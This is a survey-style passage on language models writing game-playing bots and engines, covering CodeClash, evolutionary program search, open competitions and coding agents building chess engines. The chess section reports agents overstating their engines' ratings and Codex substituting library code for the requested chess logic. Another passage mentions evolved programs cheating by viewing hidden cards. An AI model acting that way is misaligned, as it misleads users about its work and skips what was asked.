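All these rankings compare models only with one another, so they don't show how strong the models are in absolute terms. Elo ratings measure only the gaps between players, so Sonnet 4.5 could have earned its 1389 with a weak bot if the other bots were weaker. To measure a bot's absolute strength, researchers have to play it against an opponent from outside the group, such as a human-written bot.

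The first version of *CodeClash* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the eight models in the RobotRumble arena, against "gigachad", a bot written by a player called entropicdrifter. Gigachad was the highest-ranked RobotRumble bot with public source code on 31 October 2025. The two played ten tournaments of 15 rounds, with 250 games in each round. Sonnet could edit its bot before every round, while gigachad stayed the same.

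Sonnet's bots won none of the 150 rounds and none of the 37,500 games. The games are not independent, since the same two programs played 250 of them in a row, but Sonnet still had ten fresh starts and 150 chances to edit its bots. An opponent that always follows the same rules should be easier to study than one that changes, so the result is strong evidence that Sonnet was bad at finding a better strategy. However, it covers only one arena and one opponent near the top of the public leaderboard, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet could have beaten an average human entry.

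The current version of *CodeClash* replaces this test with a ladder of human-written programs, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. A model starts with the code of the weakest program and plays seven rounds against one opponent at a time. It moves up if it wins the last round and enough of the others, and keeps its edited code for the next opponent. Each model had five attempts at each ladder, and the table gives the rank of the strongest opponent it defeated in its best attempt:

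| Model | RobotRumble rank (of 58) | Core War rank (of 264) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 260 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether rank 1 is the strongest program or the weakest, and the conclusion depends on this. It calls GPT-5 mini's rank of 57 the best RobotRumble result, which would mean that a small model got past nearly every human entry. But it also says that the ladder roughly agrees with the main ranking and that a large gap to human experts remains, and these statements make sense only if rank 1 is the strongest. In that case, Sonnet 4.5 got past 16 of the 58 RobotRumble programs and 60 of the 264 Core War programs, about a quarter of each, and GPT-5 mini beat only the bottom two in RobotRumble. This reading is much more likely because it puts the models in almost the same order as their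 ratings against one another in the two arenas.

Most attempts ended because the model lost the deciding last round, often after winning several earlier ones. The researchers blame the same habits they saw in the main contest, above all unsupported conclusions from logs and untested changes. Better tools made almost no difference. When three of the models used agent software with a proper file editor and code search, four of the six results stayed the same and the other two changed by one or two ranks.

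These results are for models from 2025, and CodeClash's public leaderboard still listed the same eight in March 2026, so it offers no direct evidence about newer models. LLM Skirmish tested somewhat newer ones, but its standings include no human-written bot. StarSkirmish does include such bots, and GPT-6 Astra's occasional wins against the best of them suggest that newer models would probably also do better against gigachad. Gigachad's code is public and doesn't change, so anyone with access to Astra could repeat the 150 rounds.

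## Automated search over programs that play

The models in CodeClash decided what to change in their bots, whether to test the changes and which version to keep, and they often decided badly. Automated search leaves the model to decide only what to change. The model proposes a program, the system plays it against a pool of opponents, and a fixed rule keeps or discards it based on the results. The model then gets a program to improve, often with records of its games, and the process repeats. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini repair its simulators in a similar loop, but the simulators only had to match recorded moves, not beat opponents.

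### The loop in PolicyEvolve

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps two collections of programs. The global pool holds programs that have passed a test, and the local pool holds rejected drafts of the program in progress. The global pool starts with a single program that moves at random.

In each round, the model reads a description of the game and, once the global pool has filled up, the code of the three highest-rated programs in it. It writes a new program and fixes any errors that stop it running. The system then plays the program against opponents from the global pool. If the program wins more than 60% of its matches, it joins the global pool and the next round begins. Otherwise, it goes with its match records into a local pool, which starts each round empty. A language model acting as a critic reads the code and a compressed log of both sides' moves, then lists faults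 and suggests fixes. The model rewrites the program and the system tests it again, until a version passes.

The researchers tested this on one game, Wrestle, in which each side steers a single ball and tries to knock the other out of a ring. In the worked example, the first program scored only 0.47 against the random mover. The critic's feedback included a warning that the program could not handle several enemies and might be surrounded, although Wrestle has only one enemy. The rewritten program still improved to 0.55. A loop like this can tolerate some bad advice because a harmful change should fail the test.

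After 20 improvements, the program won all its matches against the random mover and three programs written by a model. The model wrote one in a single attempt, one after instructions to reason step by step, and one with revisions based on games against the random mover. None of these three was revised using games against a competent opponent, and the researchers included no human-written bot. The result shows that the loop improves on a single attempt, but not that it produces a strong player.

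The test for joining the pool may also be too easy. With only ten matches per test, a program exactly as strong as its opponents would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

The choice of opponents is a bigger problem. In the published formula, the chance of picking an opponent is proportional to e^R, where R is its Elo rating. A lead of ten points, which is tiny in Elo terms, would make a program e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely to be picked. Unless the actual code scales the ratings down first, new programs would almost always play against the top of the pool.

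### Why beating the latest bot is not enough

A search that tests each new bot only against the latest one can return to a bot it has already replaced. In an invented game with three bots, Rush beats Economy in 90% of games, Economy beats Defence in 80%, and Defence beats Rush in 70%. Starting from Economy, the search finds Rush, then Defence, then Economy again, even though each new bot wins at least 70% of games against its predecessor.

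A policy-space response oracle avoids this by having each new bot play against a weighted mix of all the earlier ones. The weights form a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mix that no bot in the pool can beat on average. For these three bots, the mix is 3/9 Rush, 2/9 Economy and 4/9 Defence. Rush then scores

(3 × 50% + 2 × 90% + 4 × 30%)/9 = 50%,

and so do the other two. Returning to Economy gains nothing, while a new bot that wins 65% of games against each of the three also scores 65% against the mix.

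A plain average over the pool protects less well because near-copies distort it. If the pool held three copies of Economy, one Rush and one Defence, another copy of Rush would average 70% and pass a 60% threshold. In the equilibrium, the three copies of Economy would together get the same weight as a single copy.

*Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to checkers with a small model, CodeLlama 7B. Each run started with three bots written by the model. In every round, each pair of bots played 1,000 games, and the system calculated each bot's weight in the mix. The model then read the code of every bot in the mix and wrote several candidates to beat it. The candidate with the best record over another 1,000 games joined the pool. Across 20 runs of five rounds each, the starting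 bots' weight in the mix fell faster than their share of the pool, which dropped from 100% to 37.5%, so the later bots were better on the whole, at least against other bots in the pool.

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, point out that this work had no outside opponents. They ran their own version for 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested the results against 43 human-written bots in rock-paper-scissors. A match lasts 1,000 throws, so a bot can study its opponent's habits. The table gives throws won minus throws lost:

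| Player | Average against the 43 bots | Result against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Code from one attempt, without information about opponents | +135 | −614 |
| Code from one attempt, with descriptions of opponents | +130 | −67 |
| Code revised while it was losing, with opponents' code | +160 | −38 |
| Code from a large evolutionary search (AlphaEvolve) | +51 | −25 |
| Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning | −109 | −423 |
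| Gemma 3 27B predicting every throw | +193 | −67 |

Information about the opponents made the biggest difference, cutting the worst defeat from 614 to 67. The largest search produced the most cautious players, but its worst result varied too much between runs to show a clear difference from the simpler revision method. Its players also won by much less on average. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak bots lose their weight in the mix, so the search gains little from finding ways to exploit them. The best single program from the simpler revision method combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent and would have finished between second and third in the original human competition.

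In a small poker game, more searching produced better programs. The evolved programs averaged 49.3 points against three test opponents, and their worst defeat was 4.4, compared with 40.4 and 19.6 for code from one attempt.

### Specialists and generalists in Core War

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested whether evolved programs become good in general. They used the small model GPT-4.1 mini to write programs for Core War, the shared-memory game from CodeClash. A program the model wrote in one attempt beat, on average, only 1.7% of 294 human-written programs.

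The researchers then ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of the 294 human programs. Of these, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved program. But a typical evolved program beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human programs, because the search had fitted it to a single opponent.

In the full method, each round evolves a new program against the winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs, the average winner beat or drew with a growing share of 317 human-written programs as the rounds progressed, although the search never trained on them. One program, which the researchers chose as an example, beat 80% of them. When each round used the last ten winners instead of only the latest, the number of circular trios, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77%.

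To preserve variety within each round, the search sorted programs by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best of each kind. An unusual program could then survive without immediately beating the overall leader. The results got significantly worse when the researchers kept only one program in total.

### Strong against the pool, weak outside it

A varied pool can still leave gaps. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, measured this in a capture-the-flag game at sea with three vessels on each side. They ran three search systems for 400 steps from the same four hand-written bots, then tested the results against five bots from the original pool and five that the search had never used. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the win rates were:

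| System | Against bots in the pool | Against new bots |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |

ShinkaEvolve did best against the opponents in the pool but lost about two-thirds of its games against new bots. FAMOU, the researchers' own system, adds each new champion to the pool and gives more weight to the opponent that the champion does worst against. It also replays promising programs for 20 games per opponent instead of three. These replays take more computing, so the comparison somewhat favours FAMOU. In a 2026 competition, FAMOU's program finished first in the hardware round-robin and third in simulation.

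The longer tests matter because a search picks the best of many results, and the best result is often a lucky one. Suppose 400 programs have a true win rate of 50% and each plays three games against each of five opponents. There is a 77% chance that at least one program wins 13 or more of its 15 games. In the capture-the-flag study, rankings from three games per opponent had a correlation of only 0.11 with rankings from 20 to 40 games. Removing the longer tests worsened the results more than removing any other feature, although the researchers ran each variant only once.

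Another way to find a program's weaknesses is to train an opponent to exploit them. The system in *RL-LLM-DT* (2024) trains a neural network to beat the current program, then uses a language model to analyze the lost games and fix the code. This can expose weaknesses that no bot in the pool exploits, but it requires the long training that model-written programs were meant to avoid.

### Atari programs and reinforcement learning

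Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, compared the two approaches on three Atari games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised a Python program 20 times, using a detailed record of a short stretch of play and the score from a longer test. DQN and PPO are standard reinforcement learning methods. The table gives scores, with training times in brackets:

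| Game | Model-refined program | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,669 |

The scores are broadly similar, but the program needed far less play. For Pong, 20 revisions, each with 400 recorded steps and about 4,000 test steps, add up to roughly 88,000 steps, while reinforcement learning often takes millions. It is less certain that the program saves time. Kuang and colleagues note that a faster reinforcement learning set-up, which runs 32 copies of the game at once, reaches about 450 points in Breakout in 33 minutes.

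The program also had an easier task because it received the coordinates and speeds of objects, while the standard methods learn from the screen image. Part of the saving came from human knowledge, since people had divided the program into functions and written advice into it, such as the value of digging tunnels through the bricks in Breakout. These games also have no opponent that improves, so the search mostly avoids the problems with cycles and pools.

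### Test games in place of judgement

The argument for automated search is that a model doesn't need to know which of its ideas are good if test games can be used to identify them. If only one rewrite in 100 is an improvement, 400 attempts will include at least one improvement about 98% of the time. Digital Red Queen supports this argument well. GPT-4.1 mini was asked to improve programs without seeing the results of their battles, and the search still turned very weak first attempts into useful programs. In early trials, larger models did not do significantly better.

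But a search that selects programs through test games is limited to the programs that the model proposes. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write 120 programs for MicroRTS in a small special-purpose language, broke them into fragments, and used an ordinary search program to combine these through self-play. The models' best complete program played poorly, but their fragments made the search much more efficient. Fragments of random programs made it less efficient than using no fragments. The models' programs therefore contained useful information about the game, even though the models couldn't combine it into a good player.

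Better feedback can also help more than extra attempts. In Pong, the program never scored above 7 when Claude saw only the reward from short stretches of play, but it reached the maximum of 21 when Claude also saw how full games had gone.

Selecting programs by their results in test games also favors any that win by cheating. Li, Schultz and colleagues, who evolved search methods and game knowledge for 50 games, had to check that programs for card games did not look at hidden cards. Kumar and colleagues had to patch their simulator because some model-written programs produced extremely large numbers. Test results can replace much of the model's judgement about its own code, but someone still has to choose the opponents, the number of games and the rules of the test.

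It is less clear how much the first program matters. Lv and colleagues write that its quality affects the whole process, while the capture-the-flag researchers suspect that the design of the tests matters more. Neither group compared good and bad starting programs. In Core War, runs that began with different programs slowly grew more alike in behaviour, so the first program's influence seems to fade, though the trend was visible only across many runs.

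### The cost of testing armies

Most of these experiments used games that are quick to simulate. A single 1,000-step search in Core War involved about 20,000 battles. The same number of StarCraft games, at 25 minutes each, would take 347 days at normal speed. Simulators can run faster, and many computers can share the work. But even with only three vessels per side, the capture-the-flag study needed about ten hours for each full round of testing, and it made more than 30,000 calls to language models.

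InnateCoder is the only one of these systems that its developers tested with whole armies and an economy. The search used the language models only at the start, so its cost lay almost entirely in simulated games. Moraes and colleagues played nine of the finished programs on four maps against three past winners of the MicroRTS competition. People wrote CoacAI and Mayari, while RAISocketAI learned by reinforcement learning. A draw counts as half a win:

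| Source of the fragments | CoacAI | Mayari | RAISocketAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% | 57% |
| Both | 70% | 46% | 73% | 63% |

These are good results against strong heuristic bots, especially since both models date from 2024. But adding Llama's fragments to GPT-4o's lowered the win rate against Mayari from 71% to 46%. The researchers attribute this to self-play preparing the programs for opponents written in the same small language, which none of the three winners uses.

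In larger games, both the simulator and the length of the prompt may be obstacles. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in StarCraft, because a description of the game state and the opponents' strategies might not fit in the model's context window.

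## Open competitions and developers' own reports

Anyone can enter an open competition with a bot written in any way, so bots written by language models face opponents that no researcher picked. Planet Wars AI is one of the few open competitions where players control many units and at least one entry is known to have been written by a model.

### Planet Wars AI

In Planet Wars, players send ships to capture neutral or enemy planets. According to Planet Wars RTS, the competition's website, both sides move at the same time, and the game has one version with full information and one with hidden information. The number of planets, their growth rates and the travel speed change from game to game.

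These changes make fixed rules risky. Suppose 20 ships guard a neutral planet that would produce one ship every 10 ticks. A player who captures it with 21 ships loses 20 of them, and the planet takes 200 ticks to replace them. If planets produce ships twice as fast in the next game, replacing them takes only 100 ticks. A rule such as "attack with 21 spare ships" doesn't account for this difference. A bot with a forward model can simulate the attack at the current settings and compare the result with waiting.

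TeamTitans, from the Frankfurt University of Applied Sciences, won the Planet Wars RTS competition at two conferences in 2025. In *GECCO 2025 Results*, from a conference on evolutionary computation, its entry won 99.0% of its 1,200 games. A greedy bot that looks ahead came second with 62.7%, and a simpler greedy heuristic won 58.8%. In *IEEE CoG 2025 Results*, TeamTitansV3 placed first among 33 submissions. The third-placed entry, GalacticArmada, came from LLaMEA, a system in which a language model writes programs and an evolutionary search selects among them.

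In June 2026 the organiser, Simon Lucas of Queen Mary University of London, wrote in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* (Lucas, 2026) that evolutionary coding with language models had achieved great results in many fields, "but not yet in Planet Wars", where human ingenuity and reinforcement learning had done best. TeamTitansV3 had just won again at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, by combining "smart heuristics" with a forward model that evaluates the consequences of proposed actions.

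GalacticArmada's third place among 33 is a respectable result, but it is weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 could do. Entry is voluntary, and Lucas was asking for more model-evolved entries, which suggests that few teams had tried. Lucas also thought such systems still needed some "driver skill", meaning a person who knows how to get good results from them. The summary predates two further runs, at IEEE WCCI in late June and at IEEE CoG in September. The final call for the September run went out on the Computational Intelligence and Games mailing list on 11 August.

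### Programs written without watching a game

A 2025 tournament compared models with human programmers more systematically, in a parcel delivery game. Two transport companies, each with two vehicles, bid for 50 delivery jobs, one job at a time. The lower bidder gets the job and receives the amount it bid. At the end, each company plans routes for all the jobs it won, and the company with the higher profit wins.

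A good bid depends on the jobs a company already has. Suppose one company's van will pass both addresses anyway, so a new parcel adds only 5 km, while the rival would drive 60 km for it. At a cost of 1 per km, the first company can bid 55, undercut any bid that covers the rival's cost, and make a profit of 50. A company may even benefit from taking early jobs at a loss if they put vans on routes where later jobs will be cheap. The game therefore tests strategic planning in code, but it has no armies or units to control in battle.

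Danassis (2025), in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, written with Naman Goel, entered 40 programs by four models. Each model wrote two programs with each of five kinds of prompt. Their opponents were 12 programs that graduate students had written for a course in 2020 and five simple baselines from the same university. Every pair met in 12 tournaments, which came to 38,304 matches. The table shows selected places:

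| Rank of 57 | Program | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best student | 96.6% |
| 5 | Fifth student | 86.2% |
| 6 | Best by GPT-5 | 85.2% |
| 14 | Best baseline | 73.6% |
| 17 | Best by DeepSeek R1 | 70.9% |
| 18 | Baseline that always bids the same amount | 68.9% |
| 21 | Best by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% |
| 22 | Best by Claude Opus 4.1 | 60.6% |
| 40 | Baseline that uses one vehicle and delivers one parcel at a time | 32.8% |

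Students took the first five places. Of the 40 model-written programs, 33 finished below the baseline that estimates an average cost once and bids it for every job, and 16 finished below the baseline that leaves a vehicle idle.

The students had some advantages. They had two to three weeks, and the researchers chose eight of the 12 for going furthest in the course's tournament and the other four for doing well against the baselines. The models mostly wrote their programs without seeing any results, and even the prompt that asked for a revision supplied only scores from games against the same program. In other ways the comparison favoured the models. The researchers had them fix their programs until no known bugs remained and discarded those that they could not fix, while a student program that crashed lost the match, and one crashed 184 times.

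Results also varied widely between two attempts with the same model and prompt. With the first prompt, DeepSeek's two programs came 17th and 52nd. GPT-5's two revisions of its program after criticism came 12th and 47th.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 Pro the winning student's code and asked it to make improvements. The new version won only 80% of its matches and would have come tenth. GPT-5 Pro evidently could not identify from the code alone which changes would help. Playing the two versions against each other and keeping the winner would have prevented the decline, so the experiment is stronger evidence against accepting a model's edits untested than against using models to look for improvements.

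Bots written by language models suffered a similar defeat in March 2026 in Yare, a one-on-one programming game. Its units can only move and shoot, and a match lasts less than three minutes. The developer ran a small tournament between bots by the major models and presented it in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News. A reader asked why the bots of models as powerful as Gemini 3.1 had lost to a bot named Clowder. The developer wasn't sure, but suspected poor spatial reasoning and a lack of training data on the game.

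Another reader offered a simpler explanation, that the models couldn't run or watch any games while writing their bots. The developer agreed that this was a handicap, but had already let models revise their code after reading a summary of a finished game, which helped only marginally. A summary may leave out the moment that decided the game, so the small gains don't rule out the reader's explanation. In a version of the test with more feedback, each model played ten practice rounds against a decent human-written bot and saw key moments drawn in text characters. Gemini 3.1 then did by far the best of the models, but this doesn't show whether it had caught up with Clowder.

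### Coding agents in an archived student contest

Agents that can practise and watch replays do much better against human entries. Each year the Tsinghua University Agent Competition publishes a new game, and contestants write programs and improve them through matches they arrange themselves. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (October 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues had coding agents do the same in 12 of these games, against 1,920 programs from the competition's archive.

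An agent gets the rules, the leaderboard and the source code of the program ranked 40th. It can play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and study detailed replays. It can also enter its program against the whole archive up to 16 times to learn its rating and rank. It has no limit on time or on how much text it writes. The agent is scored on its best version, so later mistakes don't lower its score.

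Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six of the 12 games, and GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3 came first in four each. No model came first in the other six, which include the games most like StarCraft. The table gives the median rank over three runs:

| Game | What players do | Archived programs | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorado | Mine gold, recruit heroes, attack a base | 323 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
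| AntWar | Build defensive towers and an economy | 114 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| AntWar2 | The same with more complex orders | 191 | 5 | 34 | 9 |
| Miracle | Command creatures on a hexagonal grid | 253 | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Generals | Expand territory and move armies | 197 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| LOTA | Control a hero in a battle along lanes | 200 | 15 | 22 | 22 |

Opus did well even where it did not win. In Generals, only nine of the 197 programs had a higher rating. However, human contestants had far less time to perfect their programs for these games than StarCraft programmers have had, and some submitted several versions of one program, which fills the lower ranks. First place also goes to the program with the highest rating, which may not have beaten the best archived program head to head. The agents tuned their programs against the same archive that was used to rank them, so the programs may do somewhat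 worse against new opponents.

Yang and colleagues point out that the six games in which no model came first mostly have longer rules. That may partly explain the results, but these games also have more archived programs, an average of 213, compared with 107 for the six games in which a model came first. The best of a larger group of programs is likely to be stronger, whatever the length of the rules.

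GLM-5.3's work on Dorado shows how an agent can improve a bot. Several heroes at one mine bring in no more gold than the best of them would alone, so the agent first spread its heroes across mines and kept track of when each mine was open. This took the bot from around 35th place to 14th. The agent then concentrated upgrades on two heroes, which brought the bot to third, and finally restricted counterattacks to cases of sustained enemy aggression, which brought it to second. Between these improvements, the agent tried a roster of four heroes and unrestricted use of a sacrifice ability. The bot fell to 46th and 43rd place, and the agent went back to its best version.

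Detailed replays seem to help. When GLM-5.3 learned only whether it had won each practice match, it came 11th instead of first in Pacman, 22nd instead of ninth in AntWar, and 23rd instead of 15th in Miracle. Only the first two gaps are larger than the differences between comparable runs. Those differences can be large, and two Pacman runs with apparently identical settings ended with ratings of 2097 and 2704.

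GLM-5.3 placed 15th in Miracle after studying replays of other programs' matches, compared with 26th in the main experiment, where it studied its own. Yang and colleagues suggest that other players' games can help an agent improve after its progress stalls. But a separate run in which GLM-5.3 studied its own replays also reached 15th, so the difference may be due to chance.

The researchers also varied the practice opponents. GLM-5.3 did worst in all three test games when it could practise only against the four strongest programs, whereas in StarSkirmish the models that practised most against strong bots scored highest. If the choice of opponents made no difference, one of the four conditions would still come last in all three games about 6% of the time, so the GLM-5.3 result is only moderate evidence. The result is plausible, though, because a weak program may lose to the very best ones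 in the same way whatever the agent changes. Letting the agent choose its opponents worked better, as did moving gradually from weaker to stronger ones in two of the games.

The researchers tripled GLM-5.3's test matches and evaluations in four games where it had done poorly, but this helped only a little. The model rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle and from ninth to sixth in AntWar2, and stayed at 17th in Generals and 22nd in LOTA.

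The finished programs were mostly heuristic bots. Yang and colleagues sorted the code of all 84 and found that, on average, 79% of the decision code consisted of fixed rules and hand-weighted scoring formulas. Another 13% searched maps, for instance for the shortest path. Only seven programs, all of them for AntWar, AntWar2 or Generals, devoted more than a tenth of their code to simulating future moves. The models rarely wrote the kind of look-ahead that helped TeamTitans win Planet Wars. Programs with a smaller share of fixed rules tended to have somewhat higher ratings, but the correlation was weak, at 0.35, and may exist because stronger models write both better rules and more code of other kinds.

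### Who wrote the entry

In a live contest, it is often impossible to tell how much of a bot a model wrote. The goal of the eighteenth annual StarCraft competition, at AIIDE in 2026, is to build the best-performing system. Its call for participants mentions techniques such as scripting, planning and opponent modelling, but has no separate category for bots written with coding assistants. The StarCraft AI Competition website offers UAlbertaBot as a starting point if entrants modify it significantly, but either a person or a coding agent can make such changes.

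Jay Scott's guess that AI coding explains the rapid progress of Steamhammer's rivals on BASIL is plausible but hard to check, because published source code doesn't record who wrote each line. Organisers could learn much more by asking entrants which parts an AI assistant wrote and whether they had tested the bot with and without those parts.

### Chess engines in 17 languages

Developers who publish their sessions with coding agents provide this kind of detail. The best-documented case involves chess engines, which need the same main parts as a strategy bot that searches: a forward model, a search and an evaluation function.

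In early 2026, Mathieu Acher, a software researcher at the University of Rennes, had Claude Code and Codex write chess engines from scratch. A preview, reposted in Lifeboat's *Coding Agents Build Chess Engines From Scratch* (2026), covered 12 programming languages and reported that some engines exceeded 2000 Elo. The full study, Acher and Jézéquel's *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (June 2026), describes 34 engines, with a working one in each of 17 languages, including COBOL, a business language from 1959, and LaTeX, which is meant for typesetting documents.

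The agents estimated their engines' strength themselves, usually through games against Stockfish at reduced strength. For the full study, the researchers measured it again, with the same reference opponents and longer thinking times for every engine. The table shows the strongest engine written from scratch in each of eight languages:

| Language | Engine's own estimate | Independent rating |
|---|---|---|
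| Java | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 |
| Rust | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 |
| Ruby | 1840 | 1753 ± 55 |
| Python | 1800 | 1616 ± 55 |
| C | 1997 | 1440 ± 193 |
| Assembly | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 |
| COBOL | 1600–1700 | 1365 ± 80 |
| SQL | 900–1020 | 523 ± 297 |

Six engines had claimed ratings above 2000, but only the Java engine also rated above 2000 in the independent test. Of the 23 engines with both a claimed and a tested rating, 20 had a claimed rating that was too high, and the median error was 283 points. An engine overrated by that much would score about 16%, rather than 50%, against an opponent whose true rating matched the engine's claimed one.

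The agents' estimates were too high because of their test methods. Chance in small samples would have made estimates too low as often as too high. The agents often allowed only 50 to 200 milliseconds per move, and Stockfish set to a nominal 2400 played closer to 2050 on the researchers' computer. When the researchers repeated 11 of the agents' own tests, nine gave nearly the same rating as before, and the new results were still 348 points too high on average.

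These errors can also mislead the agent while it works, because it uses the same tests to decide whether a change helped and when to stop. The most accurate estimates tended to come from agents that played at least 100 games at each of several opponent strengths.

Speed explains only some of the differences in strength between languages. When an agent translated the best Java engine into Rust and COBOL, the Rust version kept most of its strength, with a rating of 1922, while the COBOL version fell to 1404. But the best Ruby engine was some 300 points stronger than the best C engine, even though Ruby managed only about 20,000 positions per second and the fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million. That Ruby engine was the only one whose evaluation fully adjusted the value of a piece's position as the game moved towards the endgame. Most agents wrote the basic parts of an engine correctly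 but left out such refinements.

Even middling engines written by models play far better than some models do when they choose the moves themselves. Codex, using GPT-5.4 or an older model, wrote an engine in C that is rated 1402, while GPT-5.5 is rated at most 523 when it plays directly. The two ratings are on different scales, but that probably doesn't account for the roughly 900-point gap.

### What developers delegate and what they keep

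Acher left nearly all the technical decisions to the agents, including how to represent the board, search and evaluate positions. The agents also set up most of the testing without explicit instructions. For 26 of the 34 engines, they wrote a check that counts every sequence of legal moves up to a certain length and compares the total with published figures. A wrong total reveals a mistake in how the engine implements the rules. From the starting position, there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three.

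Acher remained responsible for the goal, the working environment and the decision to stop. This involved installing missing tools, passing on error messages and writing requests such as "improve the Elo", but never suggesting an algorithm. An audit of 374 follow-up prompts found no real breach of this rule. A typical engine in a mainstream language took about seven prompts and cost roughly $40 in computing at the study's standard rates. Engines in COBOL or Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands, took 25 to 50 prompts and cost $60 to $480.

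The researchers also had to check whether the agents had done what they asked. When Acher requested an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, Codex wrote one that used an existing Python library for the chess and CSS only to draw the board. For a Rust engine, it wrote the search and evaluation but took the rules from a library. Relying on libraries would be sensible in ordinary work, but it defeated the purpose of the experiment. In another session, Acher asked whether the chess logic of a Brainfuck engine should move to Python, and Claude argued against it.

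Building the delivery programs took much more human work. The 2025 models made few syntax errors, but their programs often ran out of time, overloaded vehicles or failed to deliver parcels they had won. The models wrote all the code, but the researchers had to test it and report each error back, sometimes 5 to 15 times for the same bug. When a model got stuck, which happened often, they had to abandon the attempt and start again.

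A developer who builds a StarCraft bot with an assistant would probably have to do more of the work personally than Acher did. An agent has no published total against which to check whether its bot scouts or retreats correctly, so someone has to choose good test opponents and study how the bot loses. Coding agents can do part of this, as they did in the Tsinghua games, but there the researchers had already prepared the opponents, the replays and a rule for keeping the best version.

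Individual success stories are weak evidence of how well such projects usually go, because people are more likely to write about the ones that worked. If 50 developers try to build a strong bot with an assistant, ten succeed and only those ten publish, readers will see a success rate of 100% instead of 20%. A single report could also mislead because results vary between runs. In the delivery tournament, one run of GPT-5 with the criticism prompt might have produced a program that beat most of the field or one that came 47th.

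A single report can still prove that something is possible. For example, one working chess engine in LaTeX shows that an agent can write one, if others can run it and inspect the code. A developer also has to report failures to show how often an agent succeeds. Acher and Jézéquel report failures including an engine in the language Mojo that never became competitive, a LaTeX engine that lost every game, and another that took more than 30 seconds per move and lost on time.
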